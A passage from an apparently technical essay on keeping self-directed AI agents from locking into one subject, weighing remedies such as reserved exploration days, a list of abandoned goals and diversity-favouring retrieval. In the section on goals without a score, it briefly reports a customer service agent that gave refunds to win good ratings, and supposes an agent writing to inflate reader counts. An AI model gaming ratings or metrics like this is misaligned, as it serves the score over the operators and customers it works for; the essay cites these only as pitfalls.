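These results suggest that an agent can learn to cope with a messy history, including its own mistakes. They bear on lock-in only indirectly, because an agent can cope well and still never question the subject it is working on, and an agent given a sequence of assigned tasks doesn't have to decide when to move on. For the training to bear directly on lock-in, some sequences would have to reward the agent for dropping an approach that had worked earlier.

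### Goals without a score

Fork-and-flush requires a score to choose a branch. If the operator of the ant agent picked one of four cleared copies at random, the result would be the same as clearing the chat once, which helped on about half of Cai and colleagues' tasks and hurt on the rest.

The operator could read all four copies' work and choose one, which takes time but brings in someone who hasn't spent a long time on ants. A language model could judge instead, but it might favour the subject it would have chosen itself, which would bring the default back. The operator could also count readers, but the agent might then write to raise the count, much as Shao and colleagues' customer service agent began giving refunds to get good ratings. Or the operator could keep all four copies running and pay four times as much.

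The instruction to choose a different approach didn't help branches win in fork-and-flush, but it may be more useful for the ant agent, whose operator may care more about variety than about winning.

Three other remedies don't need a score to select a branch. Each has some support from tests on simpler problems, but applying them to goals the agent chooses itself is a proposal that goes beyond those tests.

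**Reserved time.** The operator sets aside every tenth day for a subject the agent has never tried. The support comes from bandit problems, where Schmied and colleagues' largest model chose almost as well as a standard exploration rule once they had made it try every option. Suppose that one subject in four would suit the ant agent better than ants. In thirty days it gets three trials, and the chance that at least one is on a better subject is

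1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

One day may be too short to judge a new subject, because first attempts tend to go badly. The agent should at least compare its first glacier essay with its first ant essay, not with its thirtieth. Spending three days in a row on one subject would be a fairer trial, but it lowers the chance of having picked a better subject to 25%. Someone also has to decide what counts as untried. If the ant agent decides, it may well choose a subject close to ants, such as wasps.

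An agent could keep **a list of abandoned goals**, a written version of the Go-Explore archive that worked very well in video games. Each entry would hold the idea, the location of its files, what happened and when the agent last worked on it. Entries should leave out verdicts such as "not worth pursuing", which the agent would probably accept in a later session without checking. A list won't do much by itself, since Lim and colleagues' agent repeated attempts it had recorded as failures in its journal. So the software could also put one old entry into the context each week and require the agent to spend an hour on it.

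Some agents go back to old subjects without any such rule. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) describes Audel, an agent that thinks continuously, comes up with its own projects and often returns to an old topic. That could mean it rescues neglected ideas or keeps going back to its favourites. Dates on a list of abandoned goals would help to tell these apart.

**Retrieval that favours variety.** The software can penalise each note for resembling the notes it has already selected:

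score = relevance − similarity to the closest note already selected

Suppose the ant agent is planning another essay on ants, and the software has already picked one ant note. A second ant note has a relevance of 0.9 but a similarity of 0.8 to the first, so it scores 0.1. A glacier note has a relevance of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.1, so it scores 0.3, and the software adds it to the context. If the software ranked notes by relevance alone, the glacier note would come after every ant note in the store.

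The support for this one is weaker. Tan and colleagues found that a stored preference narrowed a model's answers less when the history also contained unrelated conversations, but they didn't test this change to the retrieval rule. The drawback is clear, since a glacier note takes up space that a useful fact about ants could have filled. The operator could limit this drawback by using the rule only when the agent chooses a new project, and ordinary retrieval while it works on one.

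### The danger of constant switching

Any of these remedies can leave an agent with many unfinished projects. Suppose ants and glaciers are equally good subjects, and the ant agent compares them every morning and moves to whichever looks better. If its judgment is no better than a coin toss, it will switch on about 15 of 30 days. If each switch takes an hour, it loses about 15 hours and gains nothing. If it compared them every ten days instead, it would switch only once or twice, but it could take up to ten days to notice that glaciers had become the better subject.

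Fork-and-flush limits switching by not interfering with the leader between rounds. Wan and colleagues found with their Qwen agent that clearing too often also has a drawback.

An agent without a score could follow a similar schedule: finish a project, review its course, and switch only if the likely gain over the rest of the run exceeded what it would lose by starting again. It would have to estimate that gain from notes it wrote while committed to the old subject, so a person or a copy of the agent with its context cleared may be better placed to do the review.
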